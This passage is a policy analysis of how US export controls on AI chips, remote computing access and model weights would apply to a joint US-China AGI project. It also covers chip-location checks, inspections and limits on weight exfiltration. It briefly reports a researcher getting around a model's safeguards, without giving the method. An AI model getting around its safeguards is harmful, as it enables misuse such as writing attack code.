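|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 trillion | 15,800 | 3,350 | 146,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 trillion | 15,800 | 4,800 | 146,000 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 trillion | 20,900 | 6,000 | 111,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 | Presumption of denial |

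The calculation gives the same result for the H200 as for the H100 because it counts only arithmetic. The H200's faster memory might reduce the time it spends waiting for data. If that let it run at 45% of peak speed, for example, the run would need about 130,000 H200s.

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the size of the run or halving the time allowed for it would double the number of chips needed. If the developers could do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, they would need little more than half the original number. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 500 times the size at which MAGIC and the MIRI draft would stop other developers, and half the size at which Forethought's treaty would require non-members to get permission.

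If its 20,000 chips were H200s, the data centre near Shanghai would need two years for this run. In 100 days it could do about a seventh of the work. It is therefore too small to train a frontier model on its own, but it could run and test finished models and try out new training methods on a smaller scale.

### Which forms need chips in China

The access-only form needs no AI chips in China, so BIS could leave the chip control fully in place.

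A project based outside China would need many chips, but they would go to the host country. The project may need an export licence for them if the host is the United Arab Emirates, but would not need one if the host is the United States. In neither case would BIS have to relax its chip control for China, provided that no Chinese company owns or runs the cluster. Researchers who log in from Beijing would come under the separate control on remote access.

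The own-chips form needs no American processors, though it may still run into US rules on the factories and memory behind the Chinese chips.

If the joint project were inside China, any chip that entry 3A090 covers would need a licence from BIS.

### Whether the H200 policy is already enough

On paper, BIS has already relaxed its rules enough to approve the data centre near Shanghai. H200s qualify for case-by-case review if the user is in China and the chips come from the United States, and BIS made a matching change to section 744.23 so that the two policies do not conflict. BIS has also approved comparable quantities of chips. According to Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, it approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba alone and a similar number for ByteDance. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips, from Nvidia and AMD together, would be enough for the whole frontier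 run.

A joint project would still have trouble meeting the conditions of the January rule, because BIS wrote them for commercial buyers. The applicant has to confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use and that no such user will have remote access to them. A cloud company can say this about its customers with some confidence, but it is harder for a project that belongs to two governments and aims to build a technology with obvious military uses. The project could keep China's armed forces and intelligence agencies away from the site, but whoever signed the application would also have to believe that neither would receive the site's results.

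The same condition shuts out organisations on the Entity List. That would exclude Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer that BIS put on the list in January 2025, unless BIS removed it or made an exception.

Under another condition, a site operator that rents out computing needs BIS's agreement to give model weights trained on the chips to any user the licence application did not disclose. A joint project would probably have to name every organisation in China that was to receive the weights, and go back to BIS to add another.

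The project also could not easily take over chips that are already in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for transfers within the country, so Tencent should expect a refusal if it asked to give the project 20,000 of its H200s. Tencent might be able to keep the chips and let the project use them remotely, but then the project would not control the site.

Finally, a licence does not oblige anyone to sell. Business Day reported that Nvidia was making very few H200s in December 2025 because it was concentrating on newer chips. Nvidia has since stopped supplying China. The rule also forbids filling Chinese orders if that would delay American ones or divert factory capacity from them. This is probably manageable for 20,000 chips, with AMD's MI325X as an alternative, but it might not be for 150,000.

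If the site needed B200s, the January policy would not help. BIS could approve them as an exception to the presumption of denial, but the project would be asking for something Trump has ruled out for at least two years.

### A licence for one site

A licence for the site would name one recipient at one address, state the number and model of the chips, and forbid the recipient from moving them or passing them to anyone else. The January rule already requires a list of remote users in China, a description of the site's physical security, and procedures for screening customers. It does not require regular inspections or ongoing checks on the chips' location, so BIS would have to add both as licence conditions.

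One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A server in Shanghai could confirm that a chip had not moved to Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least ten milliseconds. It could not rule out a move to another building in Shanghai. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

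Nvidia has begun to build tools for this purpose. It now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia also has a system called Fleet Intelligence, which is supposed to help detect diversion. A project that guards its models as closely as MAGIC proposes would have no connection to the internet, so the trusted server would have to be on site and belong to the inspectors.

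Counting the chips is simpler and probably more reliable. At eight chips per server, 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers. If someone took the 200 chips from 25 servers and left the empty cases behind, an inspector who opened 300 servers at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one empty case. A permanent team could check all 2,500 over a few weeks. Since a thief could put other chips in the cases, the inspectors would also need to compare serial numbers and run test programs.

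### The risk of diversion

Chips sent to China for one purpose may end up serving another, and recent evidence supports this worry. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Shanghai company put up a rack of Blackwell chips as collateral for a bank loan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these systems, which hold 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that on 3 December he admitted to the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting the models were trained on Blackwell chips.

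The profits are large. CNA puts the price of a Blackwell server in China at more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million. Even the 200 missing H200s in the inspection example would bring in more than $22 million.

Defenders of a site licence can reply that chips at a joint site would be harder to smuggle, because they would all go to one recipient and inspectors would know where each was supposed to be. Smuggled chips have often passed through several companies after leaving Nvidia, and Huang blamed businesses "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". The 880,000 chips that BIS approved for sale would fill 110,000 eight-chip servers, spread over many companies and data centres. An American team could not count all of those regularly, but it could count 2,500 servers in one building.

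This works well against theft but less well against misuse. Somebody could use the chips at night to train a model for the Chinese army without removing any from their racks. To detect this, the project would need its own trusted staff to approve every computing job and compare the job records with the site's electricity use.

The reply also assumes that BIS would enforce its conditions. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubts that the Commerce Department conducted any serious security review before it approved the H200 sales, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. BIS would probably examine a single site negotiated by both governments more closely than one commercial application among many, though attention tends to fade once a project is running.

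Some critics object to the sales even if no chips are diverted. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that the sales ease the strain on China and give it time to move fully to its own chips. But Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. A joint site would relieve Chinese companies less than ordinary sales do, because they could not use its chips for their own products, though their engineers could still learn from the work.

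### Whether older chips would do

The project could limit the damage from diversion or seizure by using older chips in China than elsewhere. If Beijing seized 20,000 H200s, it would gain about as many as two large Chinese internet companies have already received in total. The same number of B200s would give it as much computing power as 45,000 H200s, in chips that no Chinese company can legally import without an exceptional licence.

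Older chips cost more to run. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, but the frontier run would need more H200s, so it would draw about 102 megawatts with H200s and 64 with B200s, before cooling and networking. Powering the H200s would be expensive but feasible. With the A100, the generation before the H100, the run would need about 464,000 chips, and it is doubtful that anyone could still supply them.

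The project might not need a chip licence for light work. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. A site that only tested small models could use cards like these. Graphics cards are a poor choice for training large models because they generally have slower memory and slower connections to each other than data-centre chips. A big enough cluster of them could also count as a supercomputer under section 744.23 and need a licence.

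Older chips become a handicap if the Shanghai site has to take part in the main training run. When clusters train one model together, they normally all have to finish each step before any can start the next, so the project would have to give the H200s a smaller share of the work or leave the faster chips idle for part of each step. It would be easier to do the main run outside China and use the Shanghai site for experiments, tests and running finished models. 20,000 H200s and one licence would be enough for that work.

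## Remote access to computing power

A joint project with its computers outside China would send no chips there, but its Chinese participants would still need to use the cluster remotely. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for some remote use of this kind. The project would probably not need a licence if the cluster were in the United States, but it would need one in any other country unless the Chinese participants had only a tiny share of the computing power. BIS could issue a licence that covers only this project.

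### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

BIS formerly held that the EAR did not cover rented computing power, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It first took this position in an advisory opinion of January 2009. It confirmed the position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS let foreigners remotely use software on American servers as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

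Remote access mattered much more once China could no longer get the best chips. The licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China dates from November 2023, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). After that, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy such chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but BIS had not expressly stopped a Malaysian company from buying the same chips and renting them to the Chinese company.

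Many Chinese companies seem to have rented computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips, ranking well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Imports are only a rough guide to how much computing Chinese companies rented, because some of the chips served other customers and some were probably smuggled into China.

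BIS now says that part of this business was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 rule as requiring a supplier to have a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deals significant but contestable.

The older test could also affect a joint project. If OpenSeek, the merged lab that Goldstein and Salib propose, divided one foreign data centre equally between the two countries, the Chinese side would have exactly 50%, which is just within the limit. If China's half were in a separate building, a Chinese company might be the only remote user there, and the supplier would then need a licence under both the 2023 rule and the new one.

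### What section 744.24 requires

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR. The section still works through the supply of goods, so a company that wants to ship chips to a data centre has to answer these questions:

1. Are the goods advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology? Separately sold high-bandwidth memory does not count.
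2. Does the data centre provide computing, directly or indirectly, to or for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country? Will it do so in future?
3. Do those companies get access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the chips added together?

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the answer to all three questions is yes, and it cannot use a licence exception instead. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement, because the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

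Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the Chinese use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

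An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between linked data centres. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Two clusters that train one model together would probably meet this definition, even in different countries.

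The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, which requires a licence even if the chips do not move or change owner. The data centre's owner or operator normally needs to get the licence, even if it played no part in the original import.

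Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a significant scale before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A pending application is not enough, and operators without a licence by then "face future export restrictions". According to Legal 500, BIS has not said what happens to operators that apply in time but get no answer. A new joint project would not get the 90 days and would need its licence before Chinese companies got access above the threshold.

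BIS exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user. The operator's supplier must report the arrangement, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so an AGI project could not use this exemption.

BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial it applies to the strongest chips bound for China. But BIS has not said which factors will decide an application.

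### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H100s or H200s, about 95 eight-chip servers, without a licence under this section. For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is 333 chips.

The example frontier training run in the discussion of chips needed about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. The threshold of 757 H100s is about one two-hundredth of that number. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would take about 53 years to finish the run.

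The threshold still allows serious work. Together, 757 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10^22 useful operations a day, so they would take about 39 days to reach 10^24, the limit that MAGIC and the MIRI draft would set for other developers. By MIRI's figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many operations, which the same chips could do in about five months. A few Chinese researchers could therefore test training methods on a foreign cluster without a licence under section 744.24, but they could not take a large part in training the final model.

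This limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. Under that rule, a customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 advanced chips. The comparison is inexact because that rule's limit applied to chips shipped to one customer, while this one applies to access across linked sites.

It is unclear how BIS would measure access to a shared cluster. If a Chinese lab's researchers can send jobs to any of 146,000 chips but never use more than 700 at a time, BIS could count either 700 chips or all 146,000. The project could avoid the problem by reserving 700 chips for them and blocking their access to the rest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator has to add up the computing it provides to separate Chinese customers. If it does, ten labs with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

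### A data centre in the United States

The simplest way to avoid the licence would be to put the cluster in the United States. The legal requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS describes the control as applying to data centres "wherever located", but its explanation of the rule refers to data centres outside the United States, according to National Law Review, which concludes that the text does not cover renting computing power from an American site.

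A project that kept its chips in Virginia could let a Chinese company use them remotely without a licence under section 744.24. The project might still need a licence for training code or technical know-how that the company's staff received through their accounts. The Chinese government could also object, since the US government would have physical control of the whole cluster.

The answer is less certain if only part of the cluster is in the United States. Forethought's plan would put half the computing there and half in other founding countries. If the two halves worked as one system, they would probably qualify as linked data centres, and a company shipping chips to the foreign half might have to count Chinese use of the American half as well. The project could reduce this risk by giving Chinese participants access only to the American half and keeping the halves from sharing work, but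 would then lose much of the benefit of a joint cluster.

Congress could also extend the controls to American data centres. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill is meant to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. If the final law covered access itself, BIS might be able to require a licence without identifying an export, and its authority could extend to Chinese use of a cluster in Virginia.

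The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports everything in the November rule. The doubt seems strongest where a foreign operator has owned its chips for years and takes on a Chinese customer, because nobody ships anything. It is weaker for new chips, since BIS has long refused exports because of what the buyer would do with them. A joint project would probably need tens of thousands of new chips, so it would be unwise to rely on a court striking down the licence requirement.

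### Whether an international project counts as a Chinese user

BIS wrote its test for companies with a headquarters and perhaps a parent, so it is awkward to apply to an organisation set up by treaty, which has member governments and usually no parent company. BIS also uses "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others, which adds to the difficulty.

On an ordinary reading, an organisation based in Singapore does not have its headquarters in China, even if China pays for half of it. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes restricted users more broadly, including entities that people or organisations in China own or control. This would matter for OpenSeek if its Chinese parent held half the shares and could block decisions. BIS's summary supports the narrower reading, because it defines restricted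 users by their headquarters and ultimate parent, and treats ownership and control as things suppliers must check. A cautious supplier would probably ask BIS before shipping to OpenSeek.

A neutral headquarters may not help much, because the control also covers computing provided *for* a Chinese company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this includes a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or just provides models to it. The project in Singapore could fall under the third description if it trained a model and gave it to Alibaba, even if Alibaba never used the cluster.

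The location of the computers can also matter for the access-only form, even though it gives China very little. A project that answered Chinese companies' queries from servers in Japan would be providing models to them, and would need a licence if the computing involved exceeded the threshold. If the same servers were in Virginia, the project would not need a licence under section 744.24.

The Chinese government is a harder case. A ministry is not a company, but it could be an entity headquartered in China. The same is true of a public university. A project that shared its results only with ministries and universities could argue that it does not need a licence, but the argument would be weak because BIS introduced the control partly to keep computing power away from Chinese military and intelligence work.

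### Researchers on site and at home

WilmerHale points out that BIS does not define "remote access" in the rule. The licence requirement depends on companies having access to computing, so working in the same building as the chips does not clearly exempt a researcher.

A researcher's employer probably matters more than her nationality. Suppose a Chinese researcher leaves DeepSeek, moves to Singapore and joins the project's own staff. When she runs an experiment, the project is the user, and her nationality does not make the project a Chinese company. Nationality matters for technical data, but BIS's test for computing concerns where companies are headquartered. If DeepSeek kept paying her and lent her to the project, the computing might be for DeepSeek, especially if she was expected to bring the results back.

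Working from Beijing would not necessarily change the answer. If she were still employed by the project and used the cluster only for its work, the user would still be an organisation headquartered in Singapore. If she logged in for a Chinese institute or company, the control would apply much more clearly. The operator would find it difficult to tell from her internet connection whom she was working for, so it would probably want employment contracts and job records as evidence.

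The project could hire all its Chinese researchers directly to reduce the need for a licence. This would suit MAGIC, which would recruit its own scientists, but not a merger like OpenSeek. Even MAGIC would have to consider who received its models afterwards.

### Who would apply for the licence

The supplier would have to apply for a license before shipping new chips. Neither Nvidia nor a server maker could plausibly claim not to know that a public US-Chinese project had Chinese participants. The project would have to give its suppliers a list of participants, with their employers and their expected share of the computing.

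If Chinese participants joined after the chips had arrived, the data centre's owner or operator would have to apply for a licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day. A project that expects China to join later would do better to include Chinese participation in the first application, because otherwise it could have a finished cluster that some members are not allowed to use.

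A treaty organisation might have legal immunity in its host country, as many international organisations do, but its American suppliers would have no such immunity and would still need a licence to ship to it.

The project's location can add another licence requirement. Since November, advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil have needed a licence regardless of who uses them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host for MAGIC. Suppliers to a project there would need permission for the location and, above the threshold, for the Chinese access.

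Chips for American-headquartered companies in the five countries are exempt from the location requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American company running the cluster under contract might qualify, but its suppliers would still need a licence for Chinese access, because section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. The presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates does not override section 744.24 either. A site in Japan would be simpler, because its suppliers would need only the licence for Chinese access.

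The host government would have its own reasons to cooperate with BIS, which has said that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. The host would therefore want clear written permission before Chinese researchers started work.

### Chips in China and Chinese-designed chips

The version of the project inside China already needs a chip licence, and would probably also need permission under section 744.24. As BIS describes it, the control applies to data centres in every foreign country, including China. The 20,000 H200s near Shanghai would have an aggregate TPP of about 317 million, 26 times the threshold. BIS reviews both requests case by case for H200s, so it could presumably decide them together.

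The own-chips form needs permission only if Chinese companies also use American-designed chips abroad or benefit from a foreign cluster in some other way. If each side trained separate models on its own cluster and exchanged only reports, section 744.24 might not apply. But if the two clusters trained one model, a Chinese lab would benefit from the foreign cluster throughout the run, so the project would be in much the same position as in the outside-China form, even though China had contributed its own chips.

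### A licence for the project alone

BIS could approve a project above the threshold without changing the regulations. It could license the supply of chips to one named data centre, for use by one project, and list the Chinese organisations that may take part. Every other data centre would still need its own licence to rent more than 757 H100s to a Chinese company.

Suppose the project has 146,000 H200s in Japan and gives its Chinese partners remote access to a tenth of them. Those 14,600 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 231 million, 19 times the threshold, so the supplier needs a licence. BIS could cap the Chinese share at 14,600 chips and allow only jobs that the project's management has approved. If ByteDance then wanted to rent 14,600 chips in the same building for its own products, the project's licence would not cover it, and ByteDance could not use its engineers' project accounts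 for the work.

BIS could also require the customer screening described in the January 2026 Federal Register chip rule, and job records like those suggested for the Shanghai site. Each record could name the researcher who submitted the job, and the operator could let American inspectors check the records.

This would not prevent all commercial use. A DeepSeek employee could run an approved experiment on how models learn and later use the result in a DeepSeek product. Job records can show that she trained a model for six hours on 500 chips, but not what she learned from it. The project could limit the problem by separating its staff from those who develop products, though OpenSeek would struggle to do this without defeating the purpose of the merger.

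BIS might also worry about the precedent. If it approved 14,600 chips for Chinese partners of a joint project, the operator of a commercial data centre in Malaysia could cite the decision and ask for similar treatment. BIS could refuse under case-by-case review, but it would need to explain why a joint project deserves permission when ordinary customers do not. It could point to the agreement between the governments, the limits on who may use the chips and the inspectors' access to the records, none of which an ordinary rental contract has.

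BIS might still refuse the licence because of the project's purpose. It justifies section 744.24 by pointing to models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and an AGI project would probably produce a model that could do all of these. Approval would therefore depend on a political judgement that building the model together is safer than each country building its own. Careful conditions on the use of chips could make the licence easier to enforce, but they could not show whether joint development is safer.

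Remote access would be much easier to withdraw than chips in China. If Washington cancelled the licence, a compliant operator could close the Chinese accounts within hours, and all 146,000 chips would stay in Japan. But the Chinese partners would keep whatever they had already learned or copied.

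## Model weights and access to models

A joint project can let China use a model without giving it the weights, as long as the model runs outside China. If the project trains or runs a model in China, the weights have to be there while it does. As of December 2026, the United States has no general control on sending weights to China or on letting people there use a model, but the Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by letter, as it did in June.

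### Holding a copy, using a model and sharing the key

A model's weights are made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. If the project trained a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the weights would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable disk.

A Chinese institute that holds a copy of the model's weights can run the model whenever it likes, remove its safety training and adapt it to any purpose. It would not need many chips, because two eight-chip H200 servers, each with 1,128 gigabytes of memory, could hold the weights and leave plenty of room for the data the model is working on.

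If the institute only uses the model remotely, the operator can record its questions, refuse some of them and close the account. The institute never receives the weights, though it can learn a lot from the answers.

The two governments could also share control of the model. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that nobody could start the model until enough of the key holders agreed. China would then have a say over when the model ran, without having a copy of it.

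### The control that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first US rule to control model weights themselves. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule's new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have used five times the threshold, while DeepSeek-R1, by MIRI's figures, would have used about one twenty-fifth of it.

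Openly released models were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training used more than 10^26 operations. BIS tied this second exemption to the computing needed to match the best published model. Every stronger open release, including one from a Chinese company, could therefore have raised the threshold.

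The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of models above the threshold to any country. Applications faced a presumption of denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. Singapore was not one of them, so a MAGIC facility there would have faced that presumption even if MAGIC had no Chinese members.

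BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad. If a foreign data centre trained a large enough closed model on controlled American chips, the weights became subject to the EAR in any country. This would have covered the weights of a model trained on H200s near Shanghai.

BIS barred data centres that wanted standing approval to receive chips from storing controlled weights in China or any other D:5 country, but expressly allowed them to offer access to models through an API. So in January 2025, BIS was trying to stop China from possessing the most advanced models without restricting most uses of them.

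On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concludes that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The weights control stayed in the regulations, and National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS could revive it without notice. The November rule then removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster, so BIS would have to write a new rule or send letters to control weights again.

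### The June 2026 letters

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models the company had released days before. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The requirement applied to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

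*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon's chief executive warned officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months.

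The facts are still disputed, partly because the government did not publish the letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who saw the Amazon work described it as defensive research. He also mentions a report that officials worried that a China-linked group, which had supposedly gained access to Mythos, might copy it. That report rests on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

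The letter concerned foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, all American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter left the block on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted it on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July with additional safeguards, nineteen days after losing it. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when National Law Review described the episode later in July.

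Lutnick gave two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

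Mayer Brown's lawyers call the worldwide use of these grounds unprecedented, since section 744.22 is about particular countries and gives little reason to restrict a Canadian. But they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis. A letter that restricted only Chinese users would be easier to defend than the one Lutnick sent, so a successful challenge to the June letter might not protect a joint project's Chinese participants.

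### Whether access to a model is an export

When someone in Beijing queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. BIS's older advice was that such remote use of software is not an export. That advice was still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he treated API access as a "release" of the model, which the EAR can control.

Companies have good reasons to object. They have relied on that advice for years, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS already had power over remote access. According to Mondaq, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June letter, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's authority.

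The government's position makes more sense when we consider what the user gains. If a model writes working attack code for a user in Beijing, the user has the code, and it hardly matters that the weights never moved. Reddie describes the logic as treating access to an AI capability like access to controlled technical knowledge. An engineer can make an export by explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague, even without handing over a document, and perhaps a model that explains the same design is doing something similar.

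That argument would cover an answer containing a detailed chip design but not one containing a translated poem, whereas the June letter covered the whole model. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability. For a joint project, the choice determines whether Chinese researchers need permission once, when the project sends them the weights, or every time they ask the model a question.

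### What BIS controls now

An American developer currently generally needs a licence to send an H100 to China, but not to send the weights of a model trained on 146,000 H100s. This gap probably exists because no leading American developer wants to give its best weights away.

Several narrower rules still apply:

- A developer needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR, which would include unpublished weights made in the United States, to an organisation on the Entity List such as Zhipu.
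- It also needs one if it knows that the recipient is a Chinese military-intelligence body.
- A data centre outside the United States that provides models to Chinese companies may need a licence for its chips under section 744.24.

It is also somewhat unclear how to classify a model. The EAR control "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the other item in Anthropic's case. If BIS decided that a model's weights contained the technology for a listed item, such as an advanced chip, an existing entry might cover the weights.

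BIS could quickly impose many more restrictions by letter. It could require whichever company runs the joint project's models to get a licence before sending the weights abroad, letting Chinese users query the models, or letting Chinese employees work on them in California. According to WilmerHale, the November rule added another provision for notifying individual companies that they need licences for specified items. To restrict every developer at once, BIS could publish an entry in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list.

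For most forms of the project, relaxing this layer of controls therefore means that Washington agrees not to tighten it. An informal promise would be weak protection, given how fast Anthropic lost its foreign users. BIS could offer firmer protection through a letter like that of 26 June, listing the Chinese participants in an annex and stating that the project needs no licence for them or their employees. BIS could revoke this letter too, but participants would at least know the licensing terms on the day the project opened.

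The project should also be able to identify its users, so that it could comply with a future letter by closing Chinese participants' accounts and keep running for everyone else.

### Models that run outside China

In an access-only project, China would receive the model's outputs but not its weights. If the model were hosted in Virginia, the project would need no permission from BIS under the published rules. If BIS did impose a licence requirement by letter, it could exempt approved Chinese users and still control the weights, because permission to use a model is separate from permission to receive its weights.

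A project based outside China can also keep the weights where they are, but Chinese researchers would be much closer to them. Some would probably need direct access to the weights to study how the model works or continue training it. If BIS treated weights as technology, showing them to a Chinese scientist in Singapore could count as an export to China.

The 2025 rule had an exemption that let companies from the United States and the 18 partner countries give foreign permanent employees access to controlled weights without a licence. It would have covered a Chinese scientist employed by Anthropic, but not one employed by a treaty organisation based in Singapore. If Washington brought back the weights control in its old form, it would need to extend the exemption to the project's own staff.

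The practical danger is that somebody copies the file and takes it home. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit line. The project can make this far slower by limiting how much data may leave the building. BIS used the idea in its conditions for approved data centres, which had to set a maximum output rate for every connection to the weights and guard a connection especially closely if the weights could leak through it within six months. For the one-terabyte model, that works out as:

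10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 63,000 bytes a second

The connection could be capped at a speed that still lets a researcher read text and charts comfortably. A service with thousands of customers would send out far more data, so it would have to rely on an interface that returns only the model's answers. A speed cap does not stop somebody from carrying out a disk. Preventing that requires searches at the door and a rule that no one can copy the weights without a second person taking part.

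### Weights at a site in China

A chip licence that allowed the data centre near Shanghai to run the project's model would be of little use unless the model's weights could also be sent there. Relaxing the chip control in this way therefore means relaxing control over the weights as well.

If the site trained its own model, the weights would be in China from the start. Under the 2025 rule, the United States could have claimed authority over them because the model was trained on American chips. BIS has given up that claim, so it would have to rely on the conditions of the chip licence, which can restrict who receives a model trained at the site.

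Encryption might allow the site to run a model without letting anyone there read the weights. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support a method called confidential computing. For the Shanghai site it would work roughly like this:

1. The project sends the weights to the site in encrypted form, and they stay encrypted on its disks.
2. Each server uses secret keys built into its chips to sign a statement that the hardware is genuine and is running approved software.
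3. A key server outside China checks the statement and sends back the decryption key, in a form that only the protected part of the server can read.
4. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips' memory, which the hardware stops the site's staff from reading.

If relations broke down, the key server could stop answering. The site would lose the model the next time its servers restarted.

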